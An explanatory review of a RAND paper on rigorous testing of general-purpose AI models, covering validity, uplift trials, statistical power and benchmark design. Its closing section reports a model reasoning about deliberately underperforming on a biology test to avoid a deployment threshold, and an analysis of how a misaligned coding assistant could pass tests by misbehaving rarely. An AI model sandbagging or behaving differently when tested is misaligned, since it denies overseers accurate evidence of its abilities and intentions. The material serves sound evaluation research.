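# "Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations" by Patricia Paskov, Michael J. Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster

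## The paper, its audience and its three criteria of rigour

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, by Patricia Paskov, Michael J. Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster, is a collection of advice on testing general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which include large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published it on 1 May 2025 in Expert Insights, a series of perspectives on current policy issues, and the authors posted it to the preprint server arXiv that July.

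In this field, an evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effect it has. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers evaluate models before release, and the results influence whether and how a company releases them. Bad tests can do harm in both directions. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a later guide to one kind of evaluation, people who overestimate a model deploy it hastily and rely on it too much, while people who underestimate it grow complacent and invest too little in safety. The RAND paper draws on better practice from machine learning and from older disciplines, including statistics, psychology, economics and biology.

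Two parts of RAND did the work: the Science and Emerging Technology Program in RAND Europe, and the Technology and Security Policy Center in RAND Global and Emerging Risks. Funding came from Chris Anderson and Jacqueline Novogratz, Jaan Tallinn, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the High Tide, Sea Grape and Valhalla foundations. Open Philanthropy has written that tests of AI capabilities are "not on track" for the role people expect them to play.

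### A legal duty without a standard

The EU AI Act prompted the paper. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It places extra duties on providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

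*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. RAND published its suggestions three months before that date.

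The law required companies to evaluate their models using "standardised" protocols that nobody had written. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require such evaluations and that no standards existed to secure their quality or legitimacy. Article 55 allows for this gap. Until a harmonised European standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. But the article does not describe a good evaluation, so a company that wanted to run one in the spring of 2025 had to work out for itself what "state of the art" meant.

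*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended much of the Act in July 2026, left Article 55 unchanged. Its preamble says that late standards have made compliance with a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems, more burdensome than lawmakers expected. In research, *Principles and Guidelines* still found in May 2026 that the field lacked common standards and even a shared vocabulary.

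### Who it is for

RAND names four groups of readers. One is providers of models with systemic risk, who are bound by the Act. They could use the suggestions to plan tests that they can defend to a regulator while no official standard exists. Another is third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. They could use the suggestions as a common reference, so that they test different companies' models in similar ways. However, advice on method will not give them access to the models. Open Philanthropy points out that they already struggle to get access, and expects tighter security to make this worse.

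The list includes policymakers as readers of evaluations. An official who receives a provider's report could use the suggestions to ask how the testers chose their participants, or whether anyone else could repeat the test. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk in Washington, Wei urged evaluators who want their evaluations to influence policy to "design and disseminate them with policymakers in mind". The remaining group is academic researchers, who develop many of the tests that companies later run and could use the document to find methods from fields they did not train in.

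A list of good practices is well suited to an official who wants to know what might be wrong with a result. But a company with a legal deadline wants to know how much is enough, which no set of suggestions from a research organisation can settle.

### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

The suggestions aim at three qualities. Two of them, internal and external validity, are long-established terms in experimental methodology, and *Principles and Guidelines* takes its version of them from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell.

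*Internal validity* is the degree to which a result is true of the test setting and not a product of faulty method. Suppose a company lets its laboratory technicians choose whether to use an AI model in their ordinary work for a month, and finds that those who chose the model made fewer mistakes. The people and the work are real. The company keeps full records, and another company that copies the procedure finds the same gap. But if the best technicians were also the keenest to try the model, the model may have contributed nothing. (A purist will object that a result which is false where the company found it cannot be true anywhere else, so the study fails on external validity too. That's fair. It meets the criterion only in the sense that its people, tasks and setting are the ones that matter.)

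*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. A university might draw lots to decide which students get an AI model and which get only internet search, then give everyone a twenty-minute written quiz on laboratory procedure. Even if the comparison is clean and a second university gets the same result, the quiz scores are weak evidence about what a determined adult could do at a laboratory bench over several months.

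*Reproducibility* means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. A developer might run an excellent trial, with a fair draw, suitable participants and realistic tasks, on an unreleased version of its model. It might then update the model without keeping a record of the old version or of the instructions that participants typed. The finding may well be true, and it may hold outside the trial, but nobody can check it. This can easily happen with commercial models. *Principles and Guidelines* cites the RAND paper for the point that outsiders often cannot obtain a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its training data, so reproducing a result depends on logs, prompts and other records of the test.

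Shadish, Cook and Campbell had two further kinds of validity, and neither is among RAND's three criteria. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists weak construct validity among the problems that the RAND paper identifies, so Paskov et al. had not overlooked it. A failure of construct validity will often show up as a failure of external validity too: the students' quiz tests recall but the worry is about manual skill, so the result does not carry over. But a test can also fail on construct validity alone. A score might hold steady across every group of people and every workplace and still measure how fluently the participants write rather than how well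 they reason. Because the three criteria do not include construct validity, an evaluator has to remember to check it separately.

### The taskforce paper and the word "preliminary"

The three criteria are older than the RAND document. Paskov set them out in November 2024 with Lukas Berglund and Everett Smith of RAND and Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface, in the working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, which they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. That paper had a fourth criterion, portability, which is roughly how easily an evaluation moves from one organisation's systems to another's. The conference's abstract of the paper instead lists robustness, results reproducibility and interoperability. It seems that "robustness" became the two kinds of validity and "interoperability" became portability, or that the changes went the other way.

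Portability had been dropped by May 2025, possibly because it depends on shared formats and software, which a public body can arrange but a single evaluator mostly cannot. The 2024 paper proposed such a body, an EU GPAI Evaluation Standards Taskforce housed within the institutions that the AI Act created. The taskforce would maintain a list of systemic risks, publish standards for testing them, vet third-party evaluators, and audit evaluations before and after a model's release. It would draw its experts from academia, civil society, auditing firms and regulators. The paper also called for providers to commit to giving the taskforce access to their models, including versions without safety measures, since those measures can hide what a model can do.

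The same paper is unusually frank about how standards could do harm. Standards add work for evaluators. Too much extra work discourages newcomers when the field is short of talent, and leaves existing evaluators less room to try new methods. Standards can also create a false sense of security. Companies and officials see that a standard exists, assume that someone is managing the risk, and put less effort into other protections that might do more good. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues think this especially likely because it will be hard to tell whether the standards work. A taskforce that needs consensus for every decision might also fall behind the models. The paper proposes revising the standards every twelve months or whenever an expert alert calls for it, and having the taskforce identify cases where a standard would not make anyone safer.

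The word "suggestions" in the RAND paper's title fits this argument. If rigid rules drive evaluators away and freeze their methods, suggestions are safer to publish, because an evaluator with a better idea can ignore them. The simpler explanation for "preliminary" is that nobody knew enough. RAND describes the science of GPAI evaluations as "nascent and evolving" and offers practices that "may" promote the three criteria. The taskforce paper had likewise acknowledged sparse evidence and a lack of conclusive research. Such caution was common in the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also described its earlier list, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, as "preliminary thinking".

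Paskov continued to support standards after the suggestions came out. On 24 June 2025, less than eight weeks later, RAND published a new proposal for the EU taskforce by Paskov, Soder and Smith. The two publications are best read together. The first gives advice to evaluators who had to start work at once, and the second sets out a plan for an institution that could later replace that advice with something firmer.

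A modest title does little about the false sense of security, though. By August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) were describing the RAND paper as "a checklist" in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. That description is friendly and probably useful, but it is also how a tentative list starts to be used as a standard. A company can tick every item and feel reassured, whether or not the items were the right ones.

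### How the advice is laid out

Some of the suggestions are for human uplift studies, some are for benchmark evaluations, and the rest may apply to many types of evaluation. The paper defines a human uplift study, in words quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, as one that measures how much access to a GPAI model changes people's performance on a task "relative to status quo tools" such as internet search. Many of these studies are randomised trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The evaluator gives the items directly to the model, without a human participant.

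The paper covers both in one document, whereas later guides have tended to specialise. *STREAM* sets reporting rules for benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, while *Principles and Guidelines* is about trials with people. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, issued a best-practice document in July 2026 that covers only automated evaluations, not adversarial testing or assessments by human experts. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

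RAND also sorts the suggestions by the stage at which an evaluator needs them: design, implementation, execution and documentation. A single issue, such as which version of a model to test, can arise at all four stages. An evaluator would choose the version during design, arrange access to it during implementation, make sure that it does not change during execution, and record it in the documentation. If the company quietly updates the model during a trial, careful documentation will reveal the change but cannot repair the trial.

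The Frontier Model Forum had divided the work differently, into design, implementation, interpretation and disclosure. RAND's scheme has no separate stage for interpretation, when someone must decide what a score means for a model's release. *STREAM* later gave interpretation its own heading, under which a company should state what results would have changed its conclusion and how long its staff had to consider the actual results before deployment.

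## Suggestions for human uplift studies

Human uplift studies are usually randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. Both groups then have roughly equal numbers of skilled and motivated people, so neither skill nor motivation can easily explain a difference in the results.

Two works from 2026 give more practical detail than the RAND paper. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for such trials. The other, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, is a follow-up by Paskov, Wei and eight colleagues, published in March and revised in May. The team interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies that those practitioners had run or were running. Six of the studies were about biology, seven were about worst-case misuse, and all but one were randomised trials. The team had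 approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked at an AI company.

### Choosing the task and the comparison

Researchers who worry that a novice could make a dangerous virus cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they need a safer task that calls for the same skills. A practitioner who runs cybersecurity studies told Paskov and colleagues that if the task isn't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift". Another warned that a study has to pick one route to the harmful outcome, and finding no benefit on that route does not rule out a benefit on others. To protect external validity in particular, the interviewees suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before the study how well the task represents the real risk.

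They also suggested scoring the parts of a task separately, which can reveal help that a single pass-or-fail score would hide. For example, in a trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence, some with AI models and some with only the internet. One of the group's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the models showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks.

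What the control group can use matters as much as the task. The "status quo tools" in RAND's definition keep changing. Some studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about gave the control group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. The same model might help people much more than a search engine does, but no more than last year's free chatbot. A company could choose the comparison that gives the result it prefers and report that result truthfully. *Principles and Guidelines* credits the RAND paper with the related observation that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether those humans already have AI.

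The practitioners wanted shared conventions for common settings and a statement in each study of which tools the model would replace. One of them worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point rises a little with every study and nobody notices how far people's abilities have risen overall. A comparison with a fixed, older set of tools would reveal that rise, but it would be a poorer measure of what the newest model adds today. I expect many regulators to want comparisons with both older and current tools.

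### Recruiting people and drawing lots

The people of most interest to a safety study, such as would-be terrorists, will not sign up for it, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ. Budgets also limit who can be recruited. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. External validity depends on how closely these substitutes resemble the people a policy is about.

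Participants also vary in how well they use AI. In the Active Site trial, according to METR, 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to a model, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. The trial's results therefore depended on both the models' capabilities and the novices' skill at using them. Researchers can screen for AI experience or give everyone some training, but training changes what the study measures. Untrained novices show what people would do with the model now, while trained ones better indicate what people might do in a year or two. A company deciding whether to release a model usually cares about both.

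*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring participants' AI experience and subject knowledge before randomly assigning them to groups, then randomizing separately within each level of experience. This protects internal validity by preventing most of the experienced users from ending up in one group by chance. Researchers should also record the software, the random seed and who carried out the randomization so that others can check it. If participants work in teams and share what they learn, researchers should assign whole teams to groups.

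### Pre-registration and sample size

Before collecting data, researchers should pre-register the study by recording their hypotheses, main outcome measure, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis. Otherwise they can try many analyses and report the one that worked. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect two or three false positives even if the model has no effect. Pre-registration protects internal validity and lets outsiders compare the published analysis with the plan.

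It can also cover predictions. The Active Site result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had forecast it, and METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. If the forecasts had not been recorded, some of the forecasters might have wrongly remembered expecting the result.

The plan should also settle how many people to recruit. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The following numbers are an illustration, not RAND's. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task with ordinary tools and 35% succeed with a model. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They use a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm, in either direction, in 5% of studies of a model that makes no difference. The number of people they need in each group is

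n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)²

which rounds up to 136. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the last term is the squared gap between the groups.

| Situation | Success in control group | Success with the model | Threshold | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trial | 20% | 35% | 5% | 136 |
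| A fifth of controls secretly use the model | 23% | 35% | 5% | 221 |
| Clean trial, stricter threshold | 20% | 35% | 0.5% | 230 |
| Secret use and stricter threshold | 23% | 35% | 0.5% | 375 |

If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and gets its full benefit, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. Because the sample size formula squares the gap, the study then needs over 60% more people.

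Many real studies are smaller than any of these. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants in total. Split into two equal groups, a study of that size would detect the effect in the example only about 43% of the time. Studies can often use fewer participants if they score quality on a scale instead of recording a yes-or-no outcome, or if they give each person several tasks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats statistical power as less important for descriptive studies, in which researchers closely observe how people use a model, although it still favors larger ones. That seems right for learning what mistakes people make in the lab, but it doesn't justify concluding from a small study that a model offers no uplift.

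### Running the study

Keeping a control group away from AI is harder than keeping patients away from an experimental drug, because a participant with internet access can open a chatbot in another tab. Researchers call a control group's use of AI contamination. Practitioners' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Paying participants for success makes them behave more like determined attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

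Some of the practitioners would remove participants who cheat from the data. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned (intention-to-treat analysis), with a secondary estimate for those who followed the rules. I think this is the safer default. If mostly strong participants cheat, removing them leaves a weaker control group and exaggerates the model's benefit, while removing mostly weak ones understates it. Keeping everyone also usually understates the benefit, but it preserves the balance that random assignment created. An understatement is still dangerous in a safety study, so the amount of cheating should be reported next to the result.

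The model must also stay the same throughout a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model ran code while the team was designing its experiment but later began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. An update that reaches only some participants damages internal validity. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be valid, but the result no longer describes one particular model. Outside evaluators cannot keep a version fixed without the developer's help. The practitioners want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label versions clearly, which would also help others reproduce the result.

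Participants know whether they have an AI model, and their expectations can change how they work, but researchers can keep graders from knowing which participants had one. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the answers, applying the same scoring rules to both groups and checking that graders agree with each other. These steps support internal validity, though graders may still recognise text written by a chatbot.

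Dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. If one participant in five leaves, researchers who need 136 results per group must recruit 170. Extra recruits restore the numbers but do not remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore asks researchers to track dropouts by group and to set their exclusion rules in advance. It also describes a trial in which the control participants who struggle most drop out, leaving a more skilled control group, and concludes that this inflates the apparent effect of AI. That is backwards, because a more skilled control group would make the effect look smaller.

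### When the results go out of date

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Keeping the model version constant was still correct, but it meant that the finding was about older models by the time anyone could use it. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but to repeat an uplift study they need new participants, who by then may also have become better at using AI.

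Some of the solutions Paskov and colleagues collected would save time. Organisations could build a shared library of tasks so that each team doesn't have to start from scratch, and AI agents could stand in for people in pilot runs to expose badly designed tasks. One practitioner pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. If early access depends on capacity or geography, researchers can compare early and late users without running a full trial. This method is better suited to studying office work than weapons.

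The interview study did not test these proposals, which come from people with relevant experience. Several need cooperation from AI companies, but only one of the 16 interviewees came from one. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should be based on several studies with different designs, because a change that strengthens one kind of validity often weakens another. For instance, a long study in a real workplace is more realistic but gives colleagues more time to share the model's answers with each other.

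METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do, and using the benchmarks to cover each model in between. The post acknowledges that this works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

### The word "uplift"

"Uplift" suggests improvement, but a trial may find that a model makes no difference or makes people worse. Paskov and colleagues call the term "a misnomer" in a footnote but keep it because the field has largely settled on it. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "AI evaluation RCT" and shows that leading organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. It reports that the RAND paper uses the word broadly, for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help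 that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it with a similar focus but doesn't define the method. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance between model versions.

RAND's broad use of "uplift" seems defensible to me, since the same trial design works for both helpful and harmful tasks. But policymakers may see two reports of "uplift" and try to compare a gain in office productivity with a gain in the ability to make a weapon.

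The other, stronger criticism that names RAND is that its paper only briefly mentions mechanisms, the ways a model's output changes what people do. If a trial finds no effect, the model may have given bad advice, or participants may have ignored good advice. In the second case, the result could stop being reassuring as soon as people learn to use the model better. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends writing down the expected mechanism and the ways it might fail before the trial, then using chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to see what happened.

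It also lists gaps in existing frameworks as a group, including poor handling of model updates, of AI use spreading between participants, and of how people and models interact. Each gap is not necessarily a criticism of RAND, because the group also includes reporting rules for medical trials, some written before modern AI. Coverage varies even among these rules. For example, CONSORT-AI, a checklist for clinical trials of AI, already covers the version of the algorithm.

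### The 33 guidelines and their price

Each guideline comes with practical steps, a reason, the phase of research it applies to and the kind of validity it protects. The most demanding guideline concerns statistical evidence. For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines* lowers the usual significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, and using graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant".

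At the same power, the stricter significance threshold requires about 70% more people. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group for 80% power. Testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect.

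At the 0.5% threshold, a research team that cannot recruit more people is more likely to miss a real effect. With 136 people per group, the study in the earlier example has an 80% chance of detecting the model's benefit at the 5% threshold, but only about a 50% chance at 0.5%. That may be an acceptable trade-off for fewer false alarms when testing a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. In a study of biological weapons, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. The guidelines partly allow for this by emphasising estimates over verdicts and by suggesting tests designed to show that an effect is small. Even so, I would not use 0.5% as the point at which a company starts to worry.

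The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Laboratory studies are especially hard to scale up because researchers have to watch participants directly, both for safety and to collect data.

*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has systematically reviewed its framework, piloted it or tested whether following it improves research. It says that expert review and pilots should come before anyone uses the framework to design studies, yet elsewhere it offers the guidelines as a pre-study checklist. It also discourages partial adoption, because strength in one kind of validity cannot make up for weakness in another. That is a good reason to limit the claims made from a flawed study. But keeping the model version fixed, blinding the graders and pre-registering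 the analysis cost little compared with doubling the number of participants, and they improve even a study that is too small.

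## Suggestions for benchmark evaluations

Benchmarks cost much less than human trials, but the evaluator has to build the whole test, and a mistake in it affects the score of every model tested.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 works on evaluation practice and checked seven frameworks, including RAND's, against eleven elements of a good evaluation. By their rating RAND's paper clearly covers nine, more than any of the others. The nine include defining what a test measures, choosing metrics and running the test. It only partly covers an evaluation's goals and context, and its upkeep after release. (Reuel has written a paper with three of RAND's four authors, so this is not quite an outsider's rating.)

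The same team merged the advice in all 52 works into one checklist. The checklist gives more detail on each step, but any item may come from one of the other 51 works rather than from RAND.

Several items on the merged checklist, like RAND's cross-cutting suggestions, suit almost any evaluation. Evaluators should say which decision the result will inform, try the test on a few systems first, settle the analysis plan in advance, and explain how the tested system differs from the one customers will use. The last item matters because a bare model's score may give little information about a product that can also search the web.

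### Deciding what to measure

A developer whose model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad may want to announce that the model can reason. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses this case to distinguish several kinds of validity. Content validity depends on whether Olympiad problems cover everything that "reasoning" includes. Criterion validity depends on whether the scores agree with other accepted measures, such as tests of common sense. The score alone supports a claim about competition mathematics, but a claim about reasoning in general needs more evidence.

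Under the merged checklist, evaluators testing for a dangerous ability should also provide a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm and how. They should state beforehand which results would lead to which actions. Otherwise a company could see a score of 60% and then set the threshold for concern at 70%.

### Writing and checking the items

Some benchmark questions have wrong reference answers. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes software that writes 200-item benchmarks on request. It also describes a fairly thorough way of checking them. Two people independently judged 50 items from each benchmark for relevance, and reviewers verified all the reference answers with help from an AI model. Average pass rates ranged from 98.2% to 99.6% across the checks.

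That is good, but small error rates matter when models score near the top. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and one that scores 100% has reproduced the mistakes, perhaps because it memorised them. Reviewers who check answers with an AI model may also miss errors that the model shares. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used two independent methods to verify each answer.

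Total scores do not show which items are flawed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators to publish results for each item. For example, a question that weak models answer correctly and strong models miss is probably flawed. Users can help find such questions if they have somewhere to report them, and *BetterBench* (2024), another of the seven frameworks, includes a feedback channel among its criteria.

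In their 2024 taskforce paper, Paskov and colleagues warned that changing a test's phrasing or structure can substantially change the results. Evaluators can ask each question in several ways to see how much of a score depends on the wording.

### Keeping items out of training data

In benchmark research, "contamination" means that a model saw the test questions, or close variants, during training, not that a control group secretly used AI. The evaluator may then mistake memory for ability. The usual protection is to keep some items private. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions by Google researchers, published only about a fifth of its items.

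Keeping test questions private makes results harder to reproduce and conflicts with the call to publish item-level data. Evaluators could publish each model's result on every question, identifying the questions only by code number. Outsiders could then spot a suspicious question, though they could not see what was wrong with it. Sending private questions to a company's servers also exposes them to that company, so evaluators need an agreement that the company will not train on them.

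### Elicitation and compute

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and other methods. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. In tests of AI agents, scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the choice of scaffold had the largest effect on scores in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

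Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models. An evaluator who wants to find out what the best systems can do needs the leading products, even though this makes the results harder to compare and reproduce. A company checking whether its model has crossed a danger threshold also needs to find out the most the model can do. It should tune the scaffold on one set of questions and test on another, because the scaffold may otherwise suit only the questions it was tuned on.

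A compute budget limits how long a model may work or how many attempts it gets. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* allowed 1,800 seconds per call on standard problems and 2,700 on harder ones, and counted only the first scored reply. Setting these rules in advance stops evaluators from rerunning a model until they get a result they like. But attackers may use more compute than the evaluators did. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

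Elicitation gets surprisingly little attention given how much it influences results. Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations and filed seven of them mainly under prompting and elicitation.

### Scoring

Under the merged checklist, evaluators should decide beforehand how to treat refusals, partial answers and replies that the scoring software cannot read. If they count a refusal to discuss a pathogen as a wrong answer, a model with dangerous knowledge can appear to lack it.

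Many evaluators use another AI model to judge open-ended answers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) does this for 400 scenarios about human rights, with scores from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. A judge model may be biased towards a certain style of answer, so evaluators should compare its scores with those of people before relying on it.

### How many items are enough

As an illustration, suppose that a model answers 140 of 200 independent items correctly, a score of 70%. The items are a sample of the questions that the evaluator could have asked, and another 200 would give a slightly different score. The 95% margin of error is

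1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points. A rival that scores 76% on a separate set of 200 may simply have had easier questions. The margin on the difference between the models combines the uncertainty in both scores and comes to nearly 9 points, which is more than the gap. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, reducing it to 3 points for one model takes about 900 items.

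Comparing two models on the same questions can work better. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, and a question favours one model only when that model gets it right and the other gets it wrong.

| Comparison of 70% with 76% | Only the first model right | Only the rival right | Margin on the 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 200 | – | – | 8.7 points |
| Same 200, few disagreements | 4 | 16 | 4.3 points |
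| Same 200, many disagreements | 34 | 46 | 8.7 points |

If the two models disagree on 20 items, the gap between their scores is larger than its margin of error, so the rival seems to be better. If they disagree on 80, testing them on the same items doesn't make the comparison more precise, because two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree roughly that often.

*HEARSAYBENCH* gave all 400 scenarios to each of its 15 models, so every comparison between them is paired. Even with pairing, a very small test cannot separate models with similar scores. The harder set in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* has 25 items, and a score of 23 has an interval from 75% to 98%. Seven models solved between 22 and 25, and the paper says it cannot rank them. Even if one model solved all 25 and another 22, they would disagree on only three items, and if the two were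 equally able, all three disagreements would favour the same model one time in four by chance.

All these margins of error assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions. The margins also don't account for wrong reference answers, contamination or poor elicitation, and adding more items of the same quality will not fix those problems.

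### Repeated runs and *Humanity's First Exam*

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so evaluators should ask each question more than once. Averaging the results gives a steadier score but can hide how often the model answers wrongly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured those slips. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one correct answer per family was enough, all five scored 100%.

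Randomly scattered mistakes would explain part of that drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. If all its mistakes fell on the same few questions, it would still get four in a row right 97% of the time. The results therefore suggest that the best models' mistakes are scattered, so users cannot learn which questions to avoid. The type of mistake is more predictable, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

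The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable models are on easy questions in general. The test also has only 136 families, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points for a single model.

The standard advice partly addresses this problem. An evaluator who repeated runs and varied the wording, as the merged checklist recommends, would have the data to find it, but could still publish only the average. The right summary depends on the risk. An attacker can try again after a failure, so a misuse test should count a model as capable if it succeeds at least once in several attempts. For a model that screens medical scans, the share of cases it gets right every time is more useful. Researchers at Princeton University raised agent reliability in their comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks from NIST, the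 US standards agency.

### Human baselines

Claims that a model is "superhuman" need a human score for comparison. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, shares three authors with the RAND report. It draws on measurement theory to provide a framework for designing, executing and reporting human baselines. The team reviewed 115 published baselines using a checklist based on this framework. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly.

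Recent benchmarks show how this happens. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people took the first human test of its predecessor's private puzzles, scoring 97% and 98%. Their scores prove that people can solve the puzzles, but are little evidence of how most people would do. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, took most of its human scores from earlier studies. Its image-recognition task is probably easier than the original, so the baseline probably understates how well people would do on the new version and makes the agents look better by comparison.

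In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human score in every category of the real-world questions, even at a low reasoning effort. However, people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so *FlowBench* calls the comparison indicative. The model's lead was also twice as large on questions that involved a distance threshold, where people got 71.3% right, as on questions about relative position, where they got 87.2% right. The model may well be better at threshold questions, but people rarely judge centimetres from a single image, and two participants said that doing so felt unnatural.

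### Models that recognise a test

These suggestions assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluators can no longer rely on that. They compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Like that software, an AI model would not need desires to behave differently when tested.

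One example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Claude 3.7 took a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model's written reasoning included a plan to give enough wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. The model then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct answers.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a coding assistant that might be misaligned and insert security flaws. The company initially thinks this is 50% likely, runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so passing them all would cut the probability that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

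A misaligned assistant that recognises every test will pass them all, so the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment should stay at 50%. Disguising the tests only partly helps. With the same numbers, a misaligned assistant that cannot tell tests from real work gets the most flaws past the company by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If an assistant passes them all, the company should still consider it 27% likely to be misaligned, and a misaligned one would insert about ten flaws over 10,000 real tasks.

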